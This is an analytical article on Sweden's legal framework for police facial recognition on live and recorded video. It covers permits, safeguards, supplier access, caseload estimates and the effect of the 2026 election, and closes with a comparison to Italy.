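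The police already use facial recognition on recorded footage, and extending that system to live video might be cheaper and quicker than buying a new one. But software that works well on recordings, which an analyst can pause and review, may do worse on a crowded platform, where an officer has half a minute to decide. The police would need to retest it on live video, with volunteers walking past Swedish cameras in winter clothes and poor light.

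They should be able to answer some of these questions before the first search, since the Act requires an impact assessment by then.

Civil Rights Defenders had criticised the proposal for not specifying what software the police would use. Elias Rudberg, a board member of the Swedish digital rights association DFRI, told Flamman that a private company would very probably supply it. He feared that Sweden was handing power over society to outside companies, and that neither the government nor the police would know for certain what those companies did with the information.

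The government answered that the police are responsible for making sure the system meets all requirements in any cooperation with private companies. The police are therefore to blame if something goes wrong. Under Swedish data protection law, a supplier may handle personal data for the police only on their instructions, and the police cannot pass on their responsibility by contract.

However, Rudberg was worried about what the police know, and a rule on responsibility does not increase their knowledge. What a supplier can see depends on how the system is run. The company may never see a face if the software runs on police computers with no outside connection, but it may be able to see a lot if it hosts the system or logs in remotely to repair it. It may also want to keep difficult images to improve its product. The police could address most of the objection by running the system themselves,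 logging all outside access, forbidding the supplier to train on Swedish footage and publishing those terms.

Rudberg also said that the cameras would always register everyone's face. This is true within the area of a search while it lasts, but the law does not let the police compare faces all the time.

Flamman also noted, citing the newspaper Dagens ETC, that the Swedish police had earlier bought AI services from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The purchase is a reason to ask who will supply the face search, but it does not show that Palantir will, since the police may buy tools for combining databases from one company and face-comparison software from another.

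### Searching recorded footage

While the police prepare for live searches, they already use facial recognition extensively on recorded video. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice reported that they had used it in about a hundred cases, mainly of serious crime. During 2025 the software analysed about four years' worth of video, or some 35,000 hours, every month.

The ministry called the tool decisive in investigating a murder during the 2022 political festival in Almedalen, on the island of Gotland. The wanted man changed clothes several times, so police could not have tracked him by a particular jacket. This is much better evidence of usefulness than anything the government offered for live search, although it is a single case and the account comes from the police.

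The ministry also argued that the software protects privacy because fewer officers have to look at the footage. This is true for any one recording, but the police could hardly have found 200 people to watch film all month, so much of the footage would have gone unexamined without the software. The software therefore subjects many more bystanders to computer analysis, even though officers see fewer of them.

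No prosecutor or court has to approve these searches today. The police rely on data protection law and a 2020 consultation with the data protection authority. Article 26(10) of the AI Act will require a permit when the police search for a particular suspect or convicted person as part of an investigation. The ministry's proposal, Ds 2025:32, would set up the permit procedure. Customs officers, whom the government left out of the live search law, could also apply.

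Some searches would not need a permit. After a murder, police could compare an unknown gunman's face with a register of photographs, since the AI Act exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect. They would need a permit to search camera footage from before and after the murder for a suspect they had already singled out. The AI Act does not explain where initial identification ends, and the ministry left the question to the authorities and ultimately to the EU Court of Justice. On the ministry's reading, searches for witnesses and victims would also not need a permit.

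Where a permit is necessary, the proposed safeguards are weaker than those for live search on nearly every point.

| | Live search under the Act | Recorded material under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Offences for which police may seek a suspect | Annex II offences with four years or more in the penalty scale | Any crime |
| Who grants a permit to seek a suspect | A court | A prosecutor |
| Starting without a permit | Only if waiting could defeat the purpose; application within 24 hours | Application without undue delay, within 48 hours |
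| Limits | One month at most, and no larger area than absolutely necessary | The material named in the permit, with no fixed maximum |
| Notice to the person afterwards | Yes for people found in an investigation, with exceptions | No general duty |
| Appeal | The prosecutor, if a court refuses | Nobody |
| Reports to IMY | Every use | Once a year, possibly combining several uses |

Some of this difference is reasonable, since officers have more time to check a match in a recording and EU law itself is stricter about live search.

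In another respect, a retrospective search can be more intrusive than a live one. A live search usually shows the police where someone is now. Recordings from many cameras can show where someone has been over several weeks, whom they met and which doors they went through. The ministry gives mapping a suspect's activity as a typical reason for needing a permit. It is odd that this use, which the Prosecution Authority considered the truly sensitive one, would require no minimum level of crime and no notice afterwards.

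The ministry gave three reasons for not requiring notice: the software is an investigative tool that mainly saves work, it collects nothing new, and police already use it without notifying anyone. The last reason is weak because current practice developed without a permit system and is a poor guide to what one should contain. Notice would also be fairly easy to arrange, since each permit must identify a person, though not always by name.

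The proposal requires every search to be proportionate. A prosecutor must consider the type of crime and how much footage the police want to examine, and must find that other methods would be futile, too slow or unreasonably laborious. That last condition will seldom prevent a search, because watching a week of film from 20 cameras is laborious whatever the crime. The main limit will have to come from the seriousness of the crime, which the proposal leaves each prosecutor to weigh.

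### How recent can a recording be?

The weaker rules make the boundary between live and retrospective search more important. A significant delay separates the two. According to Sweden's Ministry of Justice, a delay is significant under the European Commission's guidelines at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

In a railway station, that may take 20 minutes. Suppose the police want to know whether a suspect caught the 21.30 train. At 22.20 they could search the platform camera's recording under the rules for retrospective identification, even without a permit to search its live pictures. The result could be nearly as useful as a live match, because the police would know which train to meet.

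The Act is still useful because only a live search lets police catch someone while he is on the platform. But police could follow someone across a city almost as well by repeatedly searching footage that is half an hour old, and the rules for those searches are much looser. Sweden could make the EU's protection against such evasion clearer with a rule that treats repeated searches of fresh recordings as live searches.

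### Thousands of permits a year

The police roughly estimated that they would need permits in 50 to 100 cases a week, or 2,600 to 5,200 a year. Customs expected 100 to 250 applications in the first year and about 1,000 a year within three years. Together, these estimates are several times the government's forecast for live search.

The ministry thought the Prosecution Authority could handle the work within its present budget. That is plausible if each decision takes an hour, since 6,000 decisions would then occupy three or four prosecutors full time. But an hour is a short time to examine the suspicion, the footage and the effect on the other people filmed. If prosecutors spent half a day on each case, the cost would be four times as high.

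Few permits would be issued at first. According to the ministry, a system that the police already used on 2 August 2026 would not need one until August 2030 unless they changed its design significantly. The tool that now processes four years' worth of footage a month could therefore stay in use for years without a prosecutor's approval.

The consultation on the proposal opened on 19 December 2025, according to Regeringskansliet's *Remiss av promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* (2025). IMY's *Yttrande över Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering* agreed that the new rules would let the police process biometric data to enforce sentences, but found another part of the proposed legal basis unclear. JO's *Yttrande över promemorian Polisens och Tullverkets användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering*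 (2026) stated that an objection from an earlier case also applied to this proposal, and that the government should consider the risks as it continued its work.

In *Promemorian Polisens och Tullverket användning av AI för biometrisk fjärridentifiering i efterhand* (2026), the Chancellor of Justice pointed out that the EU requires a permit because of the privacy risks, and contrasted this with the plan to allow no appeals against permits. The AI Act requires judicial review only when an administrative authority grants the permit. The ministry avoids that requirement by giving the decision to prosecutors, whom it regards as a judicial authority.

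### After the September election

Sweden held a parliamentary election on 13 September 2026, after the Act had taken effect and while both extensions were still in preparation. The Act will probably stay in force whichever parties govern, because every party in parliament except the Centre Party voted for it, according to Flamman. A government that depended on the Left or the Greens might come under pressure to make the changes those parties had asked for.

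The retrospective proposal is less secure. A ministry memorandum does not lapse at an election, but it becomes law only if the government turns it into a bill and parliament adopts it. It is unclear whether the government has introduced a bill since the election, or what it has said about the plan. Live search took 14 months to go from memorandum to vote. At the same pace, parliament would vote on this proposal in February 2027, after the proposed starting date of 1 January.

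A delay would matter less than the ministry expected, because the EU also moved the permit requirement to December 2027 when it postponed the high-risk rules. The proposed law covers only permits that the AI Act requires, so it would have little to regulate before then. The government therefore has time to strengthen the safeguards.

Some critics of live search might support it in doing so. A March 2026 motion in the Riksdag accepted facial recognition on recorded material for purposes such as finding missing persons and kidnapping victims or averting an imminent threat to life, but only with very strong safeguards. Ds 2025:32 goes much further and would also allow a search for the suspect in a minor theft.

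The camera inquiry that Regeringskansliet announced in July is at an earlier stage. Such an inquiry normally continues after an election, though a government can change its instructions or end it. The inquiry's proposals would then have to go through consultation and parliament. The facial recognition law took effect about two years after Åberg's report, so new camera rules may not take effect before the police are due to have their 5,000 cameras.

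### Italy

McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, that Italy had also begun using the technology, while the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

Italy had been much more hesitant a few years earlier. In 2021 its data protection authority refused to approve SARI Real Time, a police system for comparing passers-by with a list of up to 10,000 faces. The authority found no law that permitted the system, and warned of a move from watching particular people to watching everyone. Later that year parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places, except for law enforcement uses that the authority approved. It later extended the suspension to the end of 2025.

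An Italian law on AI from September 2025 required the government to draw up rules within a year for police use of the technology. Rules made under that law may be the legal basis for the October start, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The scale of the Italian system is also unclear, so it is too early to say which country has gone further. A useful comparison would need the number of authorised searches in each country, how long they lasted and how many faces the cameras scanned. The number of cameras would not be enough, because a hundred cameras that run for one evening to find a kidnapped child intrude less than ten that run all year to find a series of suspects.
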